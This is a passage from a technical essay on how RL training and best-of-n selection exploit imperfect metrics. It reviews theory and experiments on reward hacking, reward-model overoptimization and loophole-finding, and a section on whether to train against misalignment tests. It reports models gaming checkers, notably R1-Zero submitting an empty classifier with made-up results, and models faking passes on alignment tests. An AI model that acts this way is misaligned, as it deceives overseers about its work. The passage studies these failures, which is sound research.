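Paul Christiano replied that the result comes from a limit on what the model can do. Because the weights must add up to 1, the model can't become more truthful and more persuasive at once, whereas filtering can search many samples for one that is both. He wrote that with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can only come from a limit of this kind. Without the penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent, and he wasn't sure which method it would favour. Marks thought the more important restriction was that his model could only mix three fixed distributions. He also doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people observe in RLHF, because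 best-of-*n* has similar failures and his example doesn't produce them.

I find Christiano's objection convincing within its scope, but real models also have limits. The example shows that training can break a useful correlation when the model can't represent the ideal result. How often this happens in a large language model is an empirical question.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

Korbak and colleagues derive the formula that Buck used in his reply to davidad. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀, the best possible distribution is:

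π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the penalised score of any distribution π as β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π is π\*.

π\* has the same support as the original model, which is a weak guarantee for a language model. A bounded metric gives a more useful one. If scores lie between 0 and R, no output becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely. For a score between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.145, this factor is about a thousand, the same as for best-of-1,000.

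With a pass/fail score, the match with selection is even closer. As β gets smaller, π\* approaches the original distribution restricted to outputs that pass, which is what threshold selection returns. In the weekday example, a model given ideal penalised training would therefore produce a lookup table one time in three thousand, the same rate as threshold selection. In a comment on Buck's post, davidad accepted a version of this equivalence but doubted that gradient descent would reach that distribution, because the model would collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty had much effect. LawrenceC replied that one should then increase the penalty.

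Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however rare they were before training. If the developer adds a small bonus for speed and a lookup table is the fastest program, the ideal model writes only lookup tables. The same collapse would happen with a perfect metric, but the model would then write only the best program.

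There are two practical reasons not to rely heavily on the penalty. First, a weight light enough to allow much improvement gives a very high ceiling. In a small demonstration by Huang and colleagues, where scores run from 0 to 1 and β is about 0.042, the ceiling is a factor of about 19 billion. Second, the formula describes the result of training only if training finds the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping early at a chosen KL divergence, and that they can raise the score further at the same divergence without improving true quality.

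### How training can lose the best output

Training can also take an extremely long time to reach a high-scoring output that selection would find almost immediately. Huang and colleagues prove this with an example they call coverage collapse. For a single prompt, the best output scores 1 and has a starting probability of 1/6. The runner-up scores 1 − 3ε, where ε is a small number, and has a starting probability of 1/3. About 1/ε other outputs score 0 and share the remaining probability of 1/2.

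When ε is 0.0001, the runner-up scores 0.9997 and there are 10,000 worthless outputs. Selection still works well, because a batch of thirteen draws contains the best output about 91% of the time.

Without a penalty, an exact REINFORCE step changes each logit by:

α × probability of the output × (its score − the average score)

The average score starts near 0.5. Both good outputs score above it by about the same amount, but the model writes the runner-up twice as often, so the runner-up's logit rises twice as fast. Each worthless output is so rare that its logit hardly moves. As the runner-up's logit rises above the others, softmax lowers the probability of every other output, and the best output's probability falls roughly in step with those of the worthless ones. The average score keeps rising because most of the probability the runner-up gains comes from outputs that score zero.

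Once the worthless outputs are nearly gone, the main thing left to learn is the gap of 0.0003 between the two good outputs. But the formula multiplies this gap by the probability of the best output, which is now tiny. For these numbers, the theorem implies that this probability falls to between one in 10 billion and one in 220 billion at its lowest. It also implies that training needs at least 57 billion steps to settle within ε of the top score, even with a learning rate of 0.2, the highest the theorem covers.

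These figures hold with a KL penalty to the original model. To end up so close to the top score, training needs a penalty weight of about 0.0002 or less, and a penalty that light starts to raise the best output's probability again only after the output has become extremely rare. This is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' formula, which describes the end point of training, because coverage collapse happens before training reaches that point.

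Huang and colleagues also simulated a milder version. The best output scored 1 and had a starting probability of 1/16, the runner-up scored 0.8 and had a starting probability of 1/3, and a hundred other outputs scored 0. Penalised REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average score of 0.99. At the optimum of the same penalised objective, the best output has a probability of about 95%. Sampling from the original generator would take sixteen draws on average to produce that output.

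Their remedy is to reset the reference. The developers train for a while with a strong penalty, then measure the penalty from the latest model instead of the original one, and repeat. Each round is easy because it asks for only a small change. If every round reached its optimum, the probabilities after *t* rounds would be proportional to:

π₀(y) × e^(t × r(y)/β)

The best output then gains on the runner-up in every round, and its probability never falls. In the computer run, training reached 0.99 after 520 steps with a reset every ten steps, and after 2,911 with a reset every hundred. If imperfect rounds stay close enough to their optima, then on most prompts every intermediate model provably still produces a top-scoring output at least half as often as the original model does.

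The collapse theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each output. The guarantees for complete training algorithms mostly use the simple shared-feature model. All the results treat an answer as a single unit. The authors expect coverage collapse to persist in more realistic training, but their demonstration didn't use a language model.

### When the best output is an exploit

In Huang and colleagues' theory, "best" means highest-scoring, so the best output may well be an exploit. In that case, coverage collapse is desirable. Suppose the weekday developer adds a tiny bonus for speed, so that a lookup table scores 1 and an honest program 0.9997. If we treat each kind of program as a single output, the first REINFORCE step raises the logit of honest programs about 3,000 times as much as that of lookup tables, because the model writes honest programs 3,000 times as often. Training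 therefore makes the exploit rarer for a very long time. Best-of-100 returns a lookup table whenever one appears among the 100 samples, which happens about 1% of the time.

This is an exception to the argument that selection exposes fewer of a metric's flaws. The exception requires an honest output that is much more common than the exploit and scores nearly as well. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, no such output exists, and training rewards the exploit as soon as the model produces it.

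Conversely, if the common runner-up is an exploit and the best output is an honest solution, training will settle on the exploit and make the honest solution rarer, while best-of-13 would probably have returned the honest one. Someone watching only the average score would see it rise steadily in both cases.

Reference resets help training find the highest-scoring outputs, whether or not they are exploits. For a version of PPO with resets that Huang and colleagues analyse, the number of samples that guarantees a near-optimal model grows in proportion to the coverage, the average number of draws the original model needs to produce a top-scoring output. If only exploits get the top score, the theorem guarantees that training will find them with a number of samples proportional to 1/*p*. The finished model will then produce exploits most of the time if nothing else scores nearly as well.

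Resets also remove the fixed ceiling that a KL penalty provides. In the computer run, one round could make an output at most about 2.2 times as likely, but ten rounds could make it about 2,500 times as likely. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's training procedures and the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models use resets of this kind. One can therefore infer little from a strong KL penalty about how far a trained model is from the original without knowing how often the developers reset the reference.

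## What do experiments find when training and selection face the same metric?

A fair comparison between training and selection starts both from the same generator, uses the same metric, and measures the target separately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this with reward models in 2022, and a 2026 experiment on loopholes in regulations comes close to this design. Neither shows that selection is safer once both methods reach the same metric score. Other researchers have since measured the base rates of exploits before training, to see how well they predict which exploits training will find.

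### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring the target usually takes human raters, and a smooth curve needs far more ratings than most researchers can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They defined the target as the gold model's score and used a proxy model's score as the metric.

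The generator was a version of GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had learned to follow instructions from human examples. The researchers raised its proxy score with best-of-*n* and, separately, with PPO, almost always without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. A different formula described the gold score for each method:

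Best-of-*n*: R = d × (α − β × d)

Training: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gold score minus the starting model's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the data (these are not the learning rate and penalty weight from the previous section). Roughly, α describes how fast the target improves at first, and β describes how strongly it declines later. The formula for training can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

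The formulas imply that under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting average at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under training, it returns to its starting average at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* would peak at about 1,400 candidates with a gold score of 1.25. At 60,000 candidates, about forty times as many, the score would still be 1.16.

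The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. It still held when they tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats. This was a real prediction but a short extrapolation, because sixty times as many candidates raise d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the target declined more slowly. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

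Training used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*. Without a penalty, doubling the number of training steps roughly quadrupled the divergence, while doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats. Comparing the two methods at the same proxy score removed most of the difference. Training at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-*n*.

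This counts against the idea that training does worse because it breaks the correlation between metric and target. If training had broken it on a large scale, trained models would have had much lower gold scores than best-of-*n* at the same proxy score. Much of the extra KL divergence probably came from changes that affected neither score. The researchers note that such changes are possible and advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

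The experiment supports the third step of the four-step argument, that training changes the generator, and shows that the change is large. It doesn't support the stronger claim that selecting for a certain score is safer than training for it. It also doesn't show which exploits each method reaches, because the researchers measured average scores rather than counting separate exploits. If training had made some disastrous answer a thousand times more common, from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average gold score would hardly have changed.

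Random errors in the metric can't explain why the gold score declines under best-of-*n*. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. The *n*-fold limit still holds, but with thousands of candidates it allows an answer that appears once in ten thousand draws to be selected fairly often.

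A gold reward model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment. It resembles the proxies in design and may share some of their mistakes, which the experiment would then miss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the metric deliberately, unlike the ones tested.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, counted individual exploits. They built 72 simulated systems of rules in which a language model must write a plan to earn as many points as possible. In one, a traveller wants the cheapest flight. One plan the model found was to book a cheaper, longer trip, take only carry-on luggage and get off at the layover. That plan and its variations involved nine of the ten loopholes the researchers had listed for this system.

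Thirty-two of the environments come from real rules with loopholes that later amendments closed. The researchers removed those amendments and used them as an answer key. Another twenty contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last twenty move the same loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy. A second language model works out the consequences of each plan and calculates the points. The points are the metric, the purpose of the rules is the target, and a plan that obeys the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose is an exploit.

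Each method could write 60 plans per environment:

- Reinforcement learning wrote ten batches of six and updated the weights after each batch. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the next prompt.
- Iterative prompting received new rules in the same way but left the weights alone.
- Best-of-*n* wrote all 60 plans at once with the original prompt and weights.
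- Evolutionary prompting kept a population of plans and had a language model combine and alter the better ones.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that at least one of a method's plans exploited.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
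| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, evolutionary prompting narrowly on the planted loopholes, and best-of-*n* in the invented worlds. Averaged over all 72 environments, reinforcement learning found 56% of the loopholes and best-of-*n* 53%. A loophole counts as found if any of the 60 plans uses it, so these percentages measure whether a method reached a loophole at all. They don't measure how often the highest-scoring plan was an exploit.

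Liu and colleagues conclude that weight updates keep moving the search into weaknesses that the original model seldom writes about. The cleanest test compares reinforcement learning with iterative prompting, because both received new rules but only reinforcement learning changed the weights. Reinforcement learning leads by 18 percentage points on the real rules, 5 on the planted loopholes and 1 in the invented worlds. The researchers explain the smaller gaps by saying that each planted environment has its weaknesses in one place, so a search has little left to find after the first success. The comparison with best-of-*n* is less clean, because best-of-*n* was not given the added rules that pushed the other methods away from loopholes they had already used.

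The budget was also very small. Sixty draws will usually miss any exploit with a base rate far below one in sixty, and ten updates give training little time to build on an early success. The original model therefore already found most of the loopholes in this experiment fairly easily, and one would expect training and selection to be similarly able to find them.

The paper's most striking result is a 25-fold gap in points between reinforcement learning and iterative prompting, which involves no training and whose best plan scored 720. The gap comes from a single environment, about engagement on social media, and doesn't measure how many loopholes each method found. It therefore can't show how much further training goes than best-of-*n*, which found more loopholes than iterative prompting on the real rules.

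One result shows an effect that selection can't have. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the real rules, then tested it on the planted loopholes and the invented worlds. Its best saved version found over 15 percentage points more loopholes on each than models trained directly on those environments, which also puts it ahead of best-of-*n* on both. Picking the best of several saved versions inflates the result somewhat, but the result still fits the previous section's account of shared weights.

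A KL penalty made little difference. In three of the real environments, the model found 70% of the loopholes when trained without a penalty and between 67% and 73% when trained with penalties of various strengths. Sampling at a much lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, reduced the share to 57%. The model may not have changed enough in ten updates for a penalty to matter, so the penalty result is weak evidence about longer training.

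### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

If training can only reinforce an exploit that appears in its samples, the exploit's base rate should predict whether training finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to answer maths problems. The metric was the verdict of another language model, which compared each answer with the correct one.

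Some of these judges accept the words "Thought process:" or a lone opening brace as a correct answer. The largest judge in the experiment, with 35 billion parameters, accepted the brace on 85% of problems but accepted almost none of the other tricks.

Before training, Lyu and colleagues tried each of 14 such patterns on 471 problems to see how often the judge accepted it. They also drew 4,000 answers from the starting model for each set of problems to see how often it wrote the pattern. The product of the two rates is the exploit's base rate, since a pattern that the judge rejects doesn't score. Each training step used 256 answers, so they multiplied the base rate by 256 to get the expected number of rewarded exploits in the first step, which they called *exposure*.

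Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200, matched any of the 14 patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on data that included the patterns, in doses of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each, and varied which pattern got which dose across the starting models. This is a good design because it separates how often a model writes a pattern from how readily the judge accepts it.

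An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern the judge accepts most readily would have identified the right exploit in 6 of those runs, and choosing the pattern the model writes most often would have identified it in 2. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one about 97% of the time, a small improvement over the 94% achieved by the judge's acceptance rate alone.

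Six further runs tested the product more directly. In one, about 2.1% of the starting model's answers included a claim to have confirmed the result with "advanced algorithms", and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. Another empty assurance, which mentioned unspecified theorems, appeared in only 0.6% of answers, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The exposures were 3.3 and 1.35, so the researchers predicted that the "advanced algorithms" claim would take hold first, around step 82, and it did so at step 60. They correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might after noticing it, and correctly predicted the next exploit in three.

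A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. One judge scored 97.9%, and the judge it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%. But the brace fooled the more accurate judge on 63% of problems and the other on only 13%. Training on hard problems exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run.

#### What happened to rare exploits

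The model did not learn to exploit the metric's large flaws when the patterns occurred only at their natural base rates. Three runs that started without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In another such run, the model wrote only five answers of these kinds among 76,800 and did not learn to write more.

The timing of the other runs helps to explain this. Before an exploit took hold, the judge had usually rewarded it several hundred times, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. Extending that relationship to the natural base rate suggests that an exploit would need about 11,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every pattern. That is far outside the range the researchers tested, so the number is only a rough indication, and a longer run could still end in exploitation.

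Lyu and colleagues didn't run best-of-*n*, but their measurements allow a simple comparison. In the run with the "advanced algorithms" claim, the judge accepted 21% to 22% of the starting model's answers, and about 1.3% of all its answers both made the claim and were accepted. Selecting accepted answers from the fixed model would therefore have produced a set in which about 6% were this exploit. In training, an exploit that takes hold can come to fill most of what the model writes, so selection has a large advantage when the exploit is already fairly common. For the natural patterns, training stayed safe as well, at least for 300 steps.

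#### Hard problems and later takeovers

Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. This happened because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group of eight, so an accepted answer gets a larger boost when more of the others fail. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. This agrees with the previous section's argument that common honest solutions can protect a training run from an exploit, but not when the task is too hard.

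The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. In each case, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once the first exploit filled most of the answers, a typical answer already scored well, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could become more common. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate disappeared from the model's answers before it could take over, and the first exploit remained. This resembles coverage collapse, in which training makes the highest-scoring output too rare to sample.

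These later takeovers are a problem for using base rates as a safety check. An exploit that looks harmless in the starting model can become dominant after a different exploit has changed the model, which can't happen with a fixed generator.

The experiment covers one small model, 14 known patterns and fairly short training runs. A larger model might find an exploit that nobody thought to test for, and the list would then omit that exploit's exposure. Programming tasks provide some support, however. Lyu and colleagues report that in CATCH, a 2026 testbed with loopholes planted in coding tasks, the model's initial tendency to exploit them and the difficulty of earning rewards also affected when exploitation began. They also cite work on another coding task, in which fine-tuning on data with about 1% exploits was enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning.

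### Comparing models with different training

Some evidence comes from comparing finished models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with files and a command line, and recorded when they took a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a model had to train and evaluate a classifier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, found that it never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty classifier file along with made-up results.

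R1-Zero took such shortcuts in 13.9% of runs (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%) and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%), a difference too large to be chance. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

R1-Zero was not trained from V3, so this comparison does not give an exploit's base rate before and after training. Both models came from the same base model, and nobody measured how often that model takes shortcuts. V3's training examples may have made shortcuts rarer, in which case reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gap. Thaman also cautions that the two models differ in their whole post-training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also did not train on this benchmark's metric, so the comparison concerns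 a general tendency to take shortcuts.

V3 also has very few exploits. The reported sample sizes imply about 275 scored runs per model, so 0.6% is one or two exploits. Thaman gives separate rates for V3 in four families of tasks, all between 0.4% and 0.8%. These rates can't come directly from counts if each family has about sixty scored steps, because one exploit in sixty would be 1.7%. The overall difference doesn't depend on the family rates.

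Other companies' models show a similar pattern. Among OpenAI's older models, the rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. The rate must therefore also depend on what developers reward and what else they train for.

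Selection could produce a gap of this size with few candidates. If V3's shortcuts always outscored honest work, best-of-25 would return one up to 14% of the time, about as often as R1-Zero takes one in a single attempt. On harder versions of the same tasks, V3's rate was 3.9% and R1-Zero's was 22.3%, so best-of-7 could close the gap. A fixed generator can therefore offer much less protection when the tasks become harder.

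In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trained models with the same models before training. The models answered questions about images. One of the metrics depended only on the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusals. After training on this metric, the smallest model exploited it in 42.6% of its answers, as judged by a larger model. Average quality fell by about one point on a ten-point scale.

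The exploits were even more common among answers that scored higher than the starting model's answer to the same question. The same pattern would appear without training, although Yao and colleagues take it as confirmation that training created new failures. If we drew two answers from an unchanged model and looked only at the cases in which the second scored higher, exploits would be unusually common among those second answers because exploits score high. The fall in average quality is better evidence that optimizing this metric did harm. A best-of-*n* run on the same questions would have shown whether selection does less harm.

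### Does training extend a model's reach?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve. They usually measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large *k*. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them every time and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 70%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 70%. The two models are about equal at 23 attempts, and the base model does better with more. Someone who can make a hundred attempts and check them reliably would therefore do better with the base model, even though the training would look like a great success to anyone who makes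 only one attempt.

Lyu and colleagues cite Yue and others (2025) for the view that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly changes how often a model gives answers that it could already produce. Supporters of much longer training runs, such as the ProRL team, argue that training can do more than this. If the first view is right, an audit that draws enough samples from the base model should find the exploits that training would later make common, but selection with enough candidates would also reach them.

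Part of the disagreement comes from outputs that the base model could produce, but too rarely to appear in a practical number of samples. If such an output becomes common after training, one researcher may conclude that the model learned something new, and another that training amplified a rare output. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing between training and selection, because the trained model returns the output regularly and selection would almost never have returned it.

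The debate is only indirect evidence about exploits, because it concerns correct answers. With a reliable checker, the metric matches the target, and a model must be able to solve the problem to score. Exploits are often much easier to write. Any language model can produce an opening brace, so training can make that exploit common without making the model any better at mathematics.

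## How does the selection rule change the outcome as candidates are added?

Exploits can be rare among a generator's proposals and still make up most of the selected outputs, because selection discards everything that scores badly. The effect of drawing more candidates depends on the selection rule. Under threshold selection, exploits make up the same share of accepted outputs however many candidates are drawn. Best-of-*n* moves toward the highest-scoring outputs as *n* grows, and these may be better or worse than what a few draws would return. Other rules limit how much selection can raise any output's probability, which usually lowers quality somewhat.

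### Exploits among the winners

Suppose the developer with the weekday function moves on to a harder function, one that gives the date of the Chinese New Year for any year. A correct program has to calculate new moons, and in this invented example the model writes a correct one only once in ten thousand draws. It writes a lookup table of the years in the tests once in a thousand draws. All other programs fail the tests, and she keeps drawing until one passes.

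Each draw is a passing exploit with probability p_exploit and a passing honest program with probability p_honest. After a failure she simply draws again, so the program she ends up with is an exploit with probability:

p_exploit / (p_exploit + p_honest)

The chance that a passing program is a lookup table is 0.001/0.0011, or 91%, regardless of the number of draws. A search that stops after a hundred draws finds a passing program only about 10% of the time, but 91% of those programs are still lookup tables.

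A low base rate of exploits does not prevent selection from usually returning one if honest successes are even rarer. Suppose one draw in a thousand exploits the metric, one in ten thousand succeeds honestly, and a user keeps drawing until an output passes. She needs 909 draws on average. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most that number, but 909 times one in a thousand still allows a 91% chance that the selected output is an exploit.

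If a better prompt made honest programs and exploits both ten times as common, she would finish sooner but run the same risk. The risk falls to 1% when honest programs are 99 times as common as exploits. On the weekday task, they were 3,000 times as common.

### Hard tasks and incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests, as many researchers then hoped. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which both have extended versions with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, and 50 per MBPP task, then ran the extended tests on every program that had passed the original ones. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones counts as an exploit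 here, although it may just contain a bug that the original tests miss.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models would have been less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited draws, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

The models are old now, but Thaman's benchmark and Lyu, Zhao and Qin's training runs, both from 2026, also linked hard tasks to exploits.

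Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many draws a developer should make if wrong programs do damage. They counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8. Even when they assumed computation was free, the best limit on the number of draws was often below ten. When the loss from a wrong program was larger than the gain from a correct one, the best limit was sometimes zero.

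The share of exploits on any one task doesn't depend on the number of draws, but over a mixture of tasks it does, because the easy tasks, which yield few exploits, finish first. Suppose a company has 100 tasks like the weekday function and 100 like the New Year function. With up to ten draws per task, it gets passing programs for about 97 of the easy tasks and one of the hard ones, and about 1% of these programs are exploits. With no limit on draws, it gets 200 passing programs, and 91 of them are exploits. If an exploit does as much harm as an honest program does good, the net benefit drops from the value of 96 honest programs to the value of 18.

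If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, p_exploit is zero and drawing more candidates is safe even on the hardest tasks. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers in mathematics as an example. Rejecting some correct answers only makes the search longer, unless the checker rejects all of them.

### Holding a misalignment test back from training

The candidates can also be whole models. Alignment researchers debated in 2025 whether a developer who has a test for misalignment should train against it or only use it to reject finished models. The argument for only rejecting models relies on the ratio formula.

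Suppose a laboratory has a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. The laboratory also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. It trains a model with a random idea, discards the model if it fails, and repeats until one passes. Each run has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes and a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes. The laboratory therefore needs 5.6 runs on average, and the model it keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

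Suppose the laboratory instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The argument is that the finished model will probably pass and still have only a 10% chance of being aligned. This assumes that a small change in the weights can make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. Gradient descent would then make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Unlike the 50% figure, which is arithmetic, the 10% figure is a guess about how training behaves.

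Rejection helps much less when fewer of the models are aligned to begin with. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Supporters of rejection concede this but point out that several decent tests together could be as good as one excellent test. With the original numbers, three independent tests would raise the chance from 50% to almost 99%, and the laboratory would need about 14 runs. However, tests that look for similar signs of misalignment would probably miss the same models.

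#### If ideas succeed or fail together

The calculation treats each run as an independent draw with a 10% chance. Critics object that the ideas come from one research community, so perhaps alignment is easy and most of the ideas work, or alignment is hard and almost none do.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the laboratory keeps training until a model passes the test, it will always end up with a passing model, but that model is aligned only if the ideas work. The chance that it is aligned is therefore 10%, the same as without the test.

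The more models fail before one passes, the less likely the passing model is to be aligned. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 10% if the first fails and the second passes, and to about 1% if a model passes after two failures. A laboratory that suspects its ideas are strongly correlated should stop after a few failures instead of waiting for a pass. Supporters of rejection reply that even if alignment is easy, some ideas will fail, and testing helps whenever some ideas work and others don't.

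#### When training on the test is better

In one published reply's version of the result, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test probably lowers the multiplier, but it might also raise the odds before the test.

In the original example, the multiplier is 9. If training on the test makes it worthless, the multiplier falls to 1, and training has to produce aligned models more than half the time to beat rejection. In the weaker example, the multiplier is 2, so training beats rejection if it raises the share of aligned models from 1% to above 2%. A strong test is therefore worth saving for the end if it is easy to get around, while a laboratory loses little by training on a weak one.

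The reply suggests that training on a test may work best early on, when a model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still easy to change. It adds that a laboratory that can afford only one large run can't discard a failed model, so it may care most about making the first one good. It also recommends that a laboratory use failures to identify and drop bad ideas, instead of continuing to draw at random from the same list. This seems right, especially if some ideas are much better than others.

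Training on a test can also make selecting models by that test worse than accepting the first model trained. If the test penalizes a model for admitting mistakes, a mostly aligned model that reports its mistakes may fail more often than a misaligned one that hides them.

### How best-of-*n* moves toward the top score

When honest programs and exploits tie for the top score, best-of-*n* with random tie-breaking also returns them in their original proportions. A finer metric breaks the ties, so the outcome depends on which kind ranks higher.

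Suppose the developer adds tests for a few more years to the New Year task. Honest programs also pass the new tests, while a lookup table made for the old tests passes only those but still scores higher than every failed program. With 1,000 candidates, best-of-*n* returns a lookup table 57% of the time and an honest program 10% of the time. With 100,000 candidates, it returns an honest program almost every time. A bonus for speed would favour the lookup table, as it did on the weekday task.

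Wahi scores the five-output generator mentioned earlier with two different metrics. With the first, more candidates help at the start and then hurt:

| Output | Base rate | Target | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The metric ranks A, B and C correctly, but it overrates D and E, which are rare. The exact formula for best-of-*n* gives these results:

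| Candidates | Average metric | Average target | Chance of C | Chance of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 4% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 27% | 15% |
| 87 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 3% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% | 99% |

The target peaks at eight candidates. Up to that point, selection mostly replaces A and B with C. After that, D replaces C, and eventually E replaces everything. From 87 candidates on, the developer would do better with a single draw, even though the metric's average keeps rising.

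If D and E were ten times rarer, with the spare probability going to A, the target would peak at 0.85 with 20 candidates, and best-of-*n* would beat a single draw up to about 970 candidates. Selection can therefore use more candidates when exploits are rarer, but with unlimited candidates it still picks E.

Wahi also calculates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty for this metric. As the penalty gets weaker, the target rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty considered. A still weaker penalty would lower the target further, so this doesn't show that training is safer.

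Wahi's second metric, described earlier, gives the top score to output A, which is common and worthless. Under this metric, adding candidates lowers the average target value from the start, and with eight candidates it is 0.003.

#### Four possible patterns

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), by Khalaf and colleagues, derives conditions under which pushing harder on an imperfect metric must eventually lower the target. As Wahi summarises their analysis, there are four possible patterns:

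- The target keeps improving. This happens, for example, if the metric overrates every output by the same amount and so ranks them all correctly.
- The target improves and then declines, as with Wahi's first metric.
- The target declines from the start, as with his second.
- The target declines and then improves. The New Year function with extra tests follows this pattern if a wrong program costs as much as a correct one gains, because lookup tables turn up before honest programs do.

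A developer who sees the target fall between one candidate and a thousand therefore can't conclude that it will fall further, or assume that an early improvement will continue.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method that searches for the strength of selection at which the target peaks. They report that such hedging clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-*n* and needs little extra computation. But to find the peak, the developer needs a measure of the target that is independent of the metric. In the five-output example, the developer could not tell from the metric's scores alone that eight candidates are better than 32.

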